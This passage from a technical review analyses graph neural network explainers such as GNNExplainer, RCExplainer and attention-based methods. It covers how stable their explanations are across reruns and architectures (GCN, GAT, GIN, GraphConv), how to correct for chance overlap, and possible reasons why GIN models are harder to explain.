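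RCExplainer gives the opposite result on Proteins. Its reruns agree at 0.85 to 0.91, sharing more than nine edges out of ten, but its explanations for different architectures agree at only 0.37 to 0.42, with the upper figure for GraphSAGE. The explainer's randomness is far too small to account for that drop, so the change of model must have caused it.

Averaged over the six datasets, GNNExplainer's agreement is 0.46 between reruns, 0.43 with the GAT and 0.44 with the GIN. RCExplainer's agreement falls further, from 0.83 between reruns to 0.50 with the GAT and 0.57 with the GIN. GNNExplainer's smaller drop does not show that it is more stable when the architecture changes, because its agreement between reruns is so low that a real difference between two networks could easily go unnoticed.

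Some of the differences are also too small or erratic to interpret. On MUTAG, the smallest of the six datasets, the three agreement scores between TAGExplainer's reruns were 0.36, 0.43 and 0.72, and both TAGExplainer and PGExplainer agreed better across architectures than across reruns. Averaged over all explainers and datasets, agreement with the GCN's explanations is nearly the same for GAT (0.48), GIN (0.49) and GraphSAGE (0.50).

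Some of the variation between reruns comes from the explainer itself, and its developers can reduce it. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that across five runs of GNNExplainer on Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset, the average distance between the top six edges of different runs was 4.39. If that distance counts the edges found in only one of the two explanations, about four of the six edges stayed the same. Adding a term that aligns the network's internal vectors for the explanation with those for the original graph cut the distance to 2.21. For PGExplainer, the same change cut it from 1.38 to 0.13.

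In tests by Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer gave nearly identical explanations when rerun on node predictions, so it is not always this noisy. The amount of noise probably depends on the task, the settings and the similarity measure, so anyone comparing two architectures should measure it again on their own models.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two explainers that picked edges at random would still agree to some extent, especially on small graphs. If a graph has $n$ edges and each explanation contains $k$ of them at random, the expected number of shared edges is $k^2/n$. Putting this into the formula for $J$ gives approximately

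$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2n-k}$$

Mutagenicity has 133,447 edges in 4,337 molecules, or about 31 per molecule, so the chance agreement for ten edges is 0.19. IMDB-B, a set of networks linking actors who appeared in the same films, averages 97 edges per graph, so its chance agreement is 0.05. The next table lists these estimates beside the range of scores for GNNExplainer and CF² when the GCN's explanations are compared with those of the other three architectures.

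| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance at that size | GNNExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.47–0.54 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.56–0.62 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17–0.23 |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.37–0.38 |

Both explainers score well above the estimates of chance agreement, but these estimates are too low because they treat every graph as average in size. Chance agreement rises steeply as graphs get smaller, and it reaches 1 for any graph with ten edges or fewer, since both explanations then contain the whole graph. For example, if half the graphs in a dataset have 10 edges and half have 50, the formula gives 0.20 for the mean of 30 edges, but the true average chance agreement is $(1 + 0.11)/2 = 0.56$.

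GNNExplainer and CF² are different methods, yet they have exactly the same agreement for every architecture on Proteins and AIDS, and almost identical agreement on NCI1. GNNExplainer's reruns also have the same scores on Proteins and AIDS. These matches across two explainers and four types of network suggest that the scores come mainly from the dataset and may indicate the real floor. Varying graph sizes could produce such matches, and so could tied scores if the software always breaks ties in the same order.

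If chance alone gives a score of roughly 0.80 on AIDS, the scores of 0.80 to 0.87 across architectures are not evidence of stability. One can settle this with little computation by drawing two random sets of ten edges from every graph in the dataset, using the same rule for ties as the explainer's code, and averaging the coefficients.

A near-random choice of edges is not necessarily a bad explanation. Kosan and colleagues found that the quality of GNNExplainer's output stayed steady while the selected edges changed, and they infer that a graph can have several explanations of similar quality. If so, there is little reason to expect an explainer to return the same explanation twice, whether on the same network or a different one.

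Chance overlap is a larger problem for counterfactual explainers, which search for the smallest change to a graph that flips its prediction. On Mutagenicity, Kosan and colleagues found agreement of 0.94 to 0.95 between RCExplainer's counterfactuals for the GCN and those for the other architectures. They take such high values to mean that the method is insensitive to how the networks aggregate messages. However, they compare the altered graphs, and RCExplainer usually removes only about one edge. Two copies of a 31-edge molecule that have each lost a different edge still share 29 of the 31 edges, which gives a coefficient of 0.94. RCExplainer could therefore have removed a different edge for each architecture and scored about the same. Comparing the removed edges would show whether it did.

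### The missing control: two GCNs

RCExplainer's drop on Proteins shows that its explanations changed with the model, but the difference in architecture may not be the cause. The GCN and the GIN also started from different initial weights, and two GCNs trained from different seeds might disagree just as much. Kosan and colleagues trained each architecture ten times to measure its accuracy, so they had the networks to test this, but they don't report how well the explanations of different GCNs agree.

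Retraining changes a model's predictions. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 GCNs and 50 GATs on each of seven node-classification datasets. For each architecture and dataset, the runs differed only in their initial weights and in small nondeterministic hardware effects. Accuracy varied little between runs. On the Computers dataset, the GCNs had a mean accuracy of 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but two GCNs gave different labels to 10.5% of the nodes on average. Among nodes that one GCN misclassified, the other gave a different label to a third.

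These are differences in predictions, and explanations could differ more or less. On the Computers dataset, the two GCNs disagreed on only 5% of the nodes that one of them classified correctly. But two networks can reach the same correct label from different evidence, and comparing labels would not show this difference.

The closest substitute for the missing control concerns node features instead of edges. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) explains a whole class at a time. It chooses ten varied nodes from the class, computes integrated gradients for each, averages the absolute values and keeps the 20 highest-ranked features. Sahoo and Mishra repeated this on networks trained from five seeds and calculated the Jaccard coefficient between the feature sets from networks of the same architecture.

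| Dataset | GCN with GCN | GAT with GAT | GIN with GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| CiteSeer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| PubMed | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Photo | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Squirrel | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

On Cora, a set of research papers described by the words they contain, two GCNs trained with different seeds share about 19 of their top 20 words, two GATs share nine and two GINs share seven. Finding seven shared words between a GCN and a GIN would therefore not show that the change of architecture caused the disagreement, because two GINs share no more. The seeds also changed which nodes the networks trained on, so some of the instability comes from the data and not from the initial weights.

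The near-perfect agreement scores for GIN on Photo and Squirrel are probably not a success, so here too agreement needs to be checked alongside quality. When Sahoo and Mishra kept only the selected features on Squirrel, the GIN scored 0.20 in every run, which is what a network gets by assigning every node to the same one of the five classes. On Photo, it scored 0.13, close to chance for eight classes. Features that matter so little may be nearly tied in importance, and a fixed tie-breaking order would then select the same ones each time.

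Sahoo and Mishra also average these coefficients over the architectures and treat low averages as a sign of sensitivity to the choice of model. But each coefficient compares networks of the same type, so the average measures sensitivity to retraining. They compare architectures separately, using the share of a class's top 20 features that at least three of four architectures select. This share is 29% on Cora, 53% on Texas (a small network of university web pages) and 4% on Squirrel. It is a different quantity from a coefficient between two networks, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of architecture.

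Research outside graphs shows how to separate variation caused by retraining the model from variation caused by rerunning the explainer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies an explainer based on Shapley values, first varying the model's seed with the explainer's fixed, then varying the explainer's seed with the model fixed. Retraining usually caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets, and rerunning the explainer caused more on the two larger ones. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which explains recurrent networks trained on data from online courses, the model's seed mattered much more than the explainer's, which had almost no effect for two courses. Researchers therefore cannot safely assume that either source of variation is negligible on a new dataset.

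For graph networks, the full comparison needs at least four measurements of agreement: between reruns of the explainer on one network, between two GCNs, between two GINs, and between a GCN and a GIN. Suppose an explainer scores 0.85 between reruns, 0.60 between GCNs, 0.50 between GINs and 0.55 between a GCN and a GIN. Changing the architecture then lowers agreement no more than retraining does. If the last figure were 0.35, the different layers would probably explain some of the drop. Leaving out the pair of GINs would be risky because architectures can differ in how much they vary from seed to seed. In Klabunde and Lemmerich's experiments, GATs disagreed with each other more than GCNs did on six of the seven datasets.

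The comparison, like a test of transfer, should leave out graphs that either network misclassifies. On Mutagenicity, the GCN and GIN of Kosan and colleagues have error rates of 13% and 11%, so they could disagree on up to 24% of test graphs. The explanations for those graphs ought to differ, because the two networks give opposite answers.

### Feature importances in random graphs

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) examines agreement on a problem where the difference between the classes is known from theory. The networks had to distinguish Erdős–Rényi from Barabási–Albert random graphs, all with 300 nodes and about three edges per node. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, edges are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time, and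 each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, which produces a few large hubs.

Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group in which everyone has at least $k$ neighbours inside the group. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers, all of which classified every graph correctly. They then used GNNExplainer's feature mask to rate the four features from 0 to 1.

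Degree was expected to be the most important property, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. In the GCNs and GATs, however, neighbour degree and core number were mostly rated at least as important as degree. The ratings also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the network's internal vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant, as theory predicts. GIN's ratings varied most from graph to graph, possibly because GIN is better at telling graphs apart.

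They argue from this that GNNExplainer is unstable and its ratings are unreliable, but they acknowledge that the networks trained from different seeds may instead rely on different features. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they do not report results from rerunning GNNExplainer on an unchanged network.

Networks can solve this task in different ways, because degree is not the only feature that distinguishes the two types of graph. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three edges, nearly every node has core number 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, about 6% of nodes, or 19 out of 300, have fewer than three neighbours and so a core number below 3. A network could classify the graphs by checking for core numbers below 3 and ignore degree entirely, in which case a high rating for core number would be correct.

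The readout also makes degree less useful than theory suggests. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov average the node vectors, and the average degree is about six in both kinds of graph. The average of the neighbour-degree feature differs between them, because a hub raises the value for every node attached to it. A network can therefore use neighbour degree with very little processing, but it has to transform degree before averaging.

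Message passing can do that transformation, and the result depends on the layer. A GIN layer adds up the neighbours' degrees. The average of this sum over all nodes is the mean squared degree, which is larger in a graph with hubs. A GAT layer that gives every neighbour equal attention roughly computes neighbour degree. Degree and neighbour degree can thus substitute for each other, and which one a network uses may depend almost entirely on its initial weights.

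Results on a harder task fit this account. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also randomised four real networks, including the US airport network, in three ways. The first version preserves only the number of nodes and edges, the second also preserves every node's degree, and the third preserves all of this plus how often nodes of each degree connect to each other. The graph neural networks again classified everything correctly. In the second version, the rating of degree fell as the rating of neighbour degree rose for all three architectures, as expected if the models were substituting one for the other.

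Some of the ratings match the theory. The two degree-preserving versions of the airport network have identical degrees, so only the arrangement of those degrees can distinguish them. On these graphs, GNNExplainer gave degree much less weight in GINs with more than one layer than in one-layer GINs, and generally gave more weight to neighbour degree.

GNNExplainer itself could still account for some of the disagreement, since its reruns on Mutagenicity already differ on about four edges out of ten. It can also pick different features for the same network when several are each sufficient. Whatever the cause, as Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov warn more broadly, a feature rating from one trained network is poor evidence about what distinguishes the classes in general.

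Changing the features directly would help decide between the two possibilities. On the airport graphs, GNNExplainer rates the clustering coefficient as fairly important in some GCNs and almost irrelevant in the GINs. One could shuffle that feature among graphs of different classes, keep everything else fixed and run the trained networks again. If the GCN's predictions change and the GIN's do not, GNNExplainer's ratings were correct for both networks, and they differ because the networks learned different things.

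## Possible reasons why GIN is harder to explain

Longa and colleagues did not expect GIN to be the hardest architecture to explain in graph classification. They suggested that this might be because developers built and tested most explainers on GCNs, and they called for further study. Other possible reasons are a more nonlinear inner network, neighbour sums that shrink when edges are removed, a wider choice of evidence, and classes that a network predicts only by default. Each of these can be tested at least partly with the published scores.

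### GraphConv as a control

GraphConv, another of the eight architectures, also adds up neighbours without normalising:

$$h_v' = W_1 h_v + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} e_{vu}\, h_u$$

where $e_{vu}$ is the edge weight. The GINs in the study had a single-layer inner network, so before the activation they compute $W\big((1+\epsilon)h_v + \sum_u h_u\big)$. This is a GraphConv layer with every edge weight set to 1 and $W_1 = (1+\epsilon)W_2$. A GraphConv network can therefore compute anything that these GINs can. On Grid, Grid-House and House-Color, the two networks also had the same number of layers, the same widths and the same mean readout. If GIN is hard to explain because of its sums, its nonlinearity or its expressive power, GraphConv should be about as hard.

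The published ranking suggests otherwise, since GraphConv had the best explanations overall on both measures. But those explanations came from the two edge-gradient methods, which have no scores on GIN. The averages below include only explainers scored on both networks and take each explainer's score on the class it explains better.

| Dataset | Explainers | Plausibility, GIN | Plausibility, GraphConv | Fidelity, GIN | Fidelity, GraphConv |
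|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Grid-House | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stars | 8 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| House-Color | 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The Grid-House fidelity averages leave out RG-Explainer, because the appendix gives it identical plausibility and fidelity scores on GraphConv, probably through a copying error.

GraphConv is clearly ahead of the GIN only on Grid. The same five explainers average 0.64 for plausibility and 0.57 for fidelity on the GCN for that dataset, so GraphConv comes close to the GCN despite its unnormalised sums. Something more specific than the type of sum must have lowered the GIN's scores on Grid. Only one network was trained per architecture, so the cause could be how the GIN's training run turned out.

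### Settings chosen on GCN

Explainers may work best on GCN because developers chose their settings there. If so, retuning them on GIN should close the gap, and methods with almost nothing to tune should transfer well. Longa and colleagues do not report retuning any explainer for GIN, so their results can only be used to check the second prediction. CAM, plain gradients and guided backpropagation have few or no settings. Yet the study discarded ten sets of explanations on GIN for being nearly constant, and nine of them came from these three methods and Grad-CAM. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason GIN is harder to explain.

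It could still matter for GNNExplainer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He et al., 2025) shows that GNNExplainer's size penalty adds a constant $\alpha$ to the gradient of every mask value. PyTorch Geometric sets $\alpha$ to 0.005 by default. In a two-class problem, the prediction term pushes a mask value up with a strength of $(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial m$, where $p$ is the predicted probability under the current mask, $z$ the class score and $m$ the mask value. If $\partial z/\partial m$ is 0.4, the push at $p = 0.95$ is 0.02, which is larger than the penalty, so the edge stays. At $p = 0.99$ the push is only 0.004, so the penalty removes the edge.

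Two networks can need different penalties even if an edge affects their scores equally, because the right penalty also depends on how confident each network is. This might explain why GNNExplainer did worse on the GIN for Grid but better on others. A bias in an explainer's design, rather than its settings, would remain after retuning and is harder to test.

### A more nonlinear inner network

A standard GIN layer passes its sum through a small network with at least one hidden layer, which adds nonlinearity. This extra nonlinearity is not necessary for GIN to rank low, because the gap remained in the study by Longa and colleagues, where the inner network had a single layer. A hidden layer could still make a standard GIN harder to explain than theirs.

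Stacking ordinary layers already creates enough nonlinearity to cause trouble. Suppose the score depends on one edge's mask value as

$$z(m) = \text{ReLU}(4m) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(4m - 3)$$

The score rises from 0 at $m = 0$ to 3 at $m = 0.75$, then falls to 2 at $m = 1$, the full graph. Deleting the edge lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the edge is helpful. But the gradient at the full graph is −4, so a gradient explainer would mark the edge as harmful.

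He and colleagues measured how often this reversal occurs. They trained GCNs, GINs and networks with a later version of the GAT layer, each with one to five layers, on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets. They then lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for almost all edges in graph classification but only a small percentage in node classification, where it changed slightly more often in more nonlinear networks.

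These reversals can make a mask method's result depend on where the optimiser starts. He and colleagues prove that if the gradient for an edge keeps the same sign at every mask value, the best value for that edge is 1 or 0. GNNExplainer's mask values start at 0.5 on average, and its entropy penalty then pushes each value further in whichever direction it first moved.

The result gives a reason why graph classification would be harder to explain, but not why GIN would be harder than GCN, because He and colleagues describe the reversals as common to graph classification in general. Their graph networks also used layer normalisation, which rescales the internal vectors and may cause some of the reversals. A few of the GATs had learned nothing. For example, the four-layer and five-layer GATs scored exactly at chance on a sentiment dataset.

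### Sums that shrink when edges disappear

Removing edges makes a GIN's neighbour sums smaller, and the loss compounds with each layer. In a 10 × 10 grid that wraps around at its borders, all 100 nodes have four neighbours. If every feature is 1 and the layers use $W = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the first GIN layer gives each node $1 + 4 = 5$ and the second gives $5 + 4 \cdot 5 = 25$. Deleting all the vertical edges leaves ten separate rings, in which each node has two neighbours. The two layers then give $1 + 2 = 3$ and $3 + 2 \cdot 3 = 9$, so the final value falls by 64%. With a third layer, it would fall by 78%.

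In a GCN, each node's value is 1 before and after the deletion, because the weights rise from 1/5 to 1/3. The same is true of a GAT. The next table gives the output after two layers and a readout.

| Layers and readout | Full graph | Every edge masked at 0.5 | Vertical edges deleted | Only two rings kept (20 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN or GAT, mean | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN or GAT, sum | 100 | 36 | 100 | 20 |
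| GIN, mean | 25 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GIN, sum | 2,500 | 900 | 900 | 180 |

If the nodes in the training graphs had between four and six neighbours, a GIN's classifier with a mean readout was trained on values from 25 to 49. A value of 9 is outside that range, so the classifier's prediction for it is hard to trust. The GIN layer causes this distribution shift. A sum readout adds a separate shift that depends on the number of nodes and affects every architecture. In the last column, the sum readout cuts the GCN's output to a fifth, although the GCN layers give the same values as before.

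A soft mask like PyTorch Geometric's weakens messages after the layer has computed its weights, so it shrinks the GCN's output by the same 64% as the GIN's. Shrinking layer sums therefore put GIN at a disadvantage mainly when a test deletes edges, as the fidelity measure of Longa and colleagues does. They should affect plausibility much less, because measuring it doesn't involve deleting edges.

SubgraphX's results on Grid fit this prediction, since its fidelity was lower on the GIN than on the GCN but its plausibility was not. However, its fidelity on GraphConv was 0.89, more than twice the GIN's and the highest on that dataset, even though GraphConv's sums shrink in the same way. Shrinking sums also do not easily explain why average plausibility on Grid was so much lower for the GIN.

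The sum readout does not seem to be responsible either. The networks used one only on Stars, where GIN had higher average fidelity than GCN. GIN's fidelity fell furthest below GCN's on Grid and Grid-House, where the readout was a mean.

Distribution shift also affects GCNs. In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) fed the true explanation alone into a trained three-layer GCN and compared the resulting vector with the one for the full graph. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way, was 0.58 on BA-2motifs (random graphs with either a house or a ring attached) and 0.78 on MUTAG. Repeating this on a GIN would take little work and would show whether its vectors differ more than a GCN's.

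### Evidence other than the motif

Xu and colleagues proved that GIN can distinguish graphs that averaging networks cannot. A GIN might therefore classify graphs correctly using evidence other than the planted motif.

The Grid dataset contains such evidence. According to Longa and colleagues, the random part of each graph contains no squares, which suggests that it is a tree. If so, and if a single edge attaches the grid, we can calculate from the graph sizes that nodes have on average 1.87 to 1.93 neighbours in graphs without a grid and 2.20 to 2.40 in graphs with one. Since all nodes have the same feature, one GIN layer and a mean readout give one plus this average, or about 2.9 without a grid and at least 3.2 with one. A GCN's degree weights cancel much of that difference.

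A GIN that uses the average would not need to rely on the grid's nodes more than on other well-connected ones, so an accurate explanation would have low plausibility. High fidelity would normally confirm that the explanation is accurate, but on Grid the GIN's mean fidelity fell along with its plausibility. This counts only weakly against the idea that the GIN uses the average, since evidence spread over the whole graph may not fit into any small subgraph.

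Depth is a competing explanation. Fontanesi and colleagues found that shallow GINs relied more on well-connected nodes and deeper ones more on the grid. On the Grid dataset, the GIN had two layers and the GCN had three. GraphConv also had two layers and could have relied on well-connected nodes too, yet its explanations matched the grid better than the GIN's. This does not rule out depth as a reason, because two networks that could use the same shortcut do not necessarily both learn it.

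### Default classes

If default classes caused GIN's low scores, the scores should be low for the class the GIN predicts by default and normal for the class it recognises.

This accounts for the gap in plausibility on Grid-House, which disappears when the predictions being explained on both networks are of the class with both motifs. It does not account for the GIN's lower fidelity scores on Grid. The six explainers with fidelity scores for both classes on both networks average 0.34 on the GCN and 0.20 on the GIN for graphs without a grid, and 0.58 on the GCN and 0.42 on the GIN for graphs with one.

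Nothing in the GIN layer makes default classes more likely, and on House-Color the default class varied between networks for no obvious reason. If default classes matter, retraining the networks from new seeds should change the ranking of architectures.

### Why the node-classification results matter

A GIN layer does the same computation in node and graph classification, so any cause that acts through the layer alone should make GIN hard to explain in both tasks. On Shapes, however, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer reached higher plausibility on a three-layer GIN than on a three-layer GCN. This is only one dataset, and PGExplainer failed on it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sums, nonlinearity or expressive power always make explanations worse.

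GIN's high fidelity in node classification is weaker evidence, because distribution shift can raise a fidelity score as well as lower it. When most of the graph was missing, the GIN on Shapes tended to predict "base of a house". A base node has only two neighbours within its house, so a node that has lost most of its edges may resemble one. This would explain why the GIN's predictions stayed the same for base nodes but mostly changed for nodes outside the houses. The explanation is incomplete, since the top of the roof also has two neighbours and the GIN did not default to that class.

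The remaining possible reasons are specific to graph classification. One is the gradient reversals that He and colleagues found. Relatedly, Longa and colleagues suggest that gradient methods may do better on node predictions because the gradient covers only the node's neighbourhood.

GIN may also be harder to explain because of how its layers interact with the readout. GIN vectors tend to grow with the number of neighbours. In the simple setting above, one layer gives a hub with eight neighbours a value of 9 and a node with one neighbour a value of 2, so the hub counts far more in the average. A method that computes importance from the last layer's vectors could then rank hubs above grid nodes, as CAM may have done on Grid. This problem would not arise in node classification, which has no readout. Retraining with all node vectors rescaled to the same length before the readout would test this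 explanation.

### Remedies for distribution shift

Several methods try to keep the graphs an explainer tests close to the training graphs. Zhang, Luo and Wei fill the gap left by the removed edges with part of another graph. Their method, MixupExplainer, draws a random graph $b$ from the dataset, removes the explanation of $b$, and joins what is left to the explanation of graph $a$:

$$M^{\text{mix}} = M_a + (A_b - M_b)$$

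Here $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the edge masks of the two graphs, and $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of $b$. A few random edges connect the two parts. The explainer searches for the mask $M_a$ that makes the model's prediction for the mixed graph match its prediction for $a$. This method can be added to GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.

The next table gives plausibility scores without and with mixing, measured on edges and averaged over ten runs. The last column gives two cosine similarities to the full graph's vector, first for the explanation alone and then for the mixed graph.

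| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Similarity to the full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.88 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.94 |
| BA-Community | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.64 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.90 |
| MUTAG | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.85 |

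The gains are smallest on Tree-Circles, where there was little shift to correct, and on BA-Shapes, where both explainers already did well. They are largest on BA-2motifs, a graph-classification dataset. Zhang, Luo and Wei left out fidelity because distribution shift distorts that measure too. They explained only a three-layer GCN, so their results support the claim that shift harms explanations but don't show whether it harms them more on GIN.

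Mixing may also help a GIN less than a GCN. It adds other nodes to the readout, but apart from a few random edges between the two graphs, it does not replace the neighbours that the explanation's nodes have lost. In the wrapped grid, the nodes in the rings would still have values near 9. With a sum readout, the total could even be too high, because the mixed graph contains the nodes of both original graphs.

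The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that an explanation is independent of the rest of its graph. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption as too simple. In Grid, for example, the random part has 15 to 30 nodes in graphs without a grid but only 6 to 21 in graphs with one. Attaching a nine-node grid to a 30-node random part gives a graph of 39 nodes, while no training graph has more than 30.

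Their own method, ProxyExplainer, uses the model's prediction for a proxy graph in place of its prediction for the explanation alone. It builds the proxy from the original graph with two auto-encoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it. One reconstructs the explanation, and the other, a variational auto-encoder, produces a randomly altered version of the rest of the graph. Training alternates between making proxies resemble the original graphs and finding a small explanation whose proxies keep the label. A later paper, *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), extends the idea with a combination of parametric and non-parametric optimisation.

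Like PGExplainer, ProxyExplainer scores edges from the model's own node vectors. PGExplainer lost quality on GIN more consistently than any other method. If the node vectors are part of the reason, correcting the distribution shift may not be enough.

Soft masks are another source of shift. *From Binary to Continuous* (Chen, Ni et al., 2025) points out that models train on unweighted graphs, so fractional edge weights make the gradients unreliable, especially for small explanations. In the wrapped grid, soft masking affects the GCN more than the GIN. The GIN's output is 9 whether half the edges are deleted or every edge is masked at 0.5. The GCN's output stays at 1 when half the edges are deleted but falls to 0.36 when every edge is masked at 0.5.

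*Beyond Soft Masks* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that soft masks also undermine mixing, because irrelevant edges with small weights get into the mixed graph. Its Hard-Perturbation Mixup Explainer (HPME) uses graph pooling, which condenses a graph into fewer parts, to select a subgraph that fully includes or fully excludes each edge. It then mixes graphs by replacing whole structures instead of adding weighted masks. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real datasets.

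The abstracts of the proxy-graph papers and *Beyond Soft Masks* report gains by dataset type, not by architecture, so they do not show whether either approach helps on GIN or GAT, or helps more there than on GCN.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could test each possible cause by changing one thing at a time from a shared baseline. In the baseline, GCNs and GINs would have the same depth, width and readout, and each would be trained from at least ten seeds. The same set of graphs could serve two tasks, deciding whether a graph contains a grid and deciding whether a node belongs to one. Nodes should have the same average number of neighbours in graphs with and without a grid, so that the networks cannot detect a grid from that average.

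| Proposed cause | Change | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on GCN | Retune each explainer on each network | The gap closes for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but not for plain gradients |
| Nonlinear inner network | Give the GIN one, two or three inner layers | The gap widens with each layer |
| Shrinking sums | Rescale the sums after deleting edges | GIN's fidelity rises and its plausibility stays the same |
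| Other evidence | Bring back the difference in average neighbours | GIN's plausibility falls further than GCN's |
| Default classes | Compare each class separately across seeds | The gap follows the default class and changes from seed to seed |
| Interaction with the readout | Rescale node vectors before the readout and retrain | The gap closes for graphs and does not change for nodes |

Rescaling the shrunken sums requires no retraining. If a node keeps two of its four neighbours, the evaluation multiplies their sum by $4/2$. In the wrapped grid, this restores the values to 5 and then 25, while predictions for complete graphs stay the same. Rescaling would be misleading for a GIN that classifies by counting neighbours, because it hides the change in the count that the deletion caused. This is another reason to equalise the average number of neighbours first.

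## Explaining graph attention networks from their attention weights

A GAT computes an attention coefficient for every neighbour, and the simplest explainer uses these coefficients as edge importance. It does badly if it averages them over the layers and much better if it multiplies them along the paths that messages take. Neither version accounts for what the messages contain.

### Averaging the coefficients

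A GAT with three layers and eight heads has 24 coefficients for each direction of an edge, and an explainer has to turn them into one number. Ying and colleagues take the mean over all layers. They note that a direct neighbour can also be two steps away if the graph has cycles, so it is not obvious which layer's coefficient to use. Luo and colleagues also average over layers. If there are several heads, the coefficients are usually averaged over those too.

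Both groups use this average as a baseline for their own explainers. The table gives plausibility measured on edges, using the attention scores listed in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and the original GNNExplainer scores listed in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Together, these scores reproduce the 43.0% gain on Tree-Grid that Ying and colleagues report.

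| Explainer | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer, original | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| GNNExplainer, 2023 rerun | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The comparison between attention weights and GNNExplainer is weaker than it looks because the attention scores come from a separately trained GAT, so both the explainer and the model differ. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* reran GNNExplainer and got scores below the attention baseline on three of the four datasets.

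The attention scores may also depend little on training. BA-Shapes has no node features. If all nodes start with the same vector, their vectors stay identical in every layer of a GAT, and a node with $d$ neighbours gives each neighbour a coefficient of $1/(d+1)$. Edges into nodes with few neighbours then rank highest. Nodes in the houses have two to four neighbours, while nodes outside them have about ten on average, so even an untrained GAT would tend to pick out the houses.

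### What a coefficient leaves out

Ying and colleagues object that an averaged attention coefficient gives an edge the same importance for every node's prediction, even though the edge can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant for another's.

A coefficient also doesn't reflect the content of the message. In the GAT formula, node $u$ contributes $\alpha_{vu} W h_u$ to node $v$, and the coefficient is only one factor in that product. In the running example, changing the attention vector from $(0, \ln 2)$ to $(0, -\ln 2)$ gives coefficients of 0.29 for $v$, 0.26 each for $a$ and $b$, and 0.19 for the hub $c$. The contributions are 0.29 for $v$, 0.51 each for $a$ and $b$, and 0.78 for $c$. The hub therefore has the smallest coefficient but the largest contribution.

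Attention coefficients are never negative, so they cannot show that a message counts against the predicted class. They are also the same for every class, so a user who asks why a GAT chose one label over another gets the same edges whichever two labels are compared.

In a deeper network, a large coefficient in an early layer matters only if later layers pass the message on. If node $w$ gives $u$ a coefficient of 0.9 in the first layer, but $v$ gives $w$ only 0.01 in the second, almost nothing from $u$ reaches $v$ along that path.

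Researchers in language processing have argued over similar problems for years. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) summarises the main positions. Jain and Wallace found that attention often did not correlate with gradient-based importance and that different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the conclusion depends on the test used, such as checking whether a model does just as well with uniform attention. According to *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026), the consensus is that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions.

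### Static attention

The original GAT has a further limitation that its name tends to hide. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, prove that each attention head ranks neighbours in the same order for every node. They split the attention vector into two halves, one for each node of the pair:

$$s_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}_1^{T} W h_v + \mathbf{a}_2^{T} W h_u\big)$$

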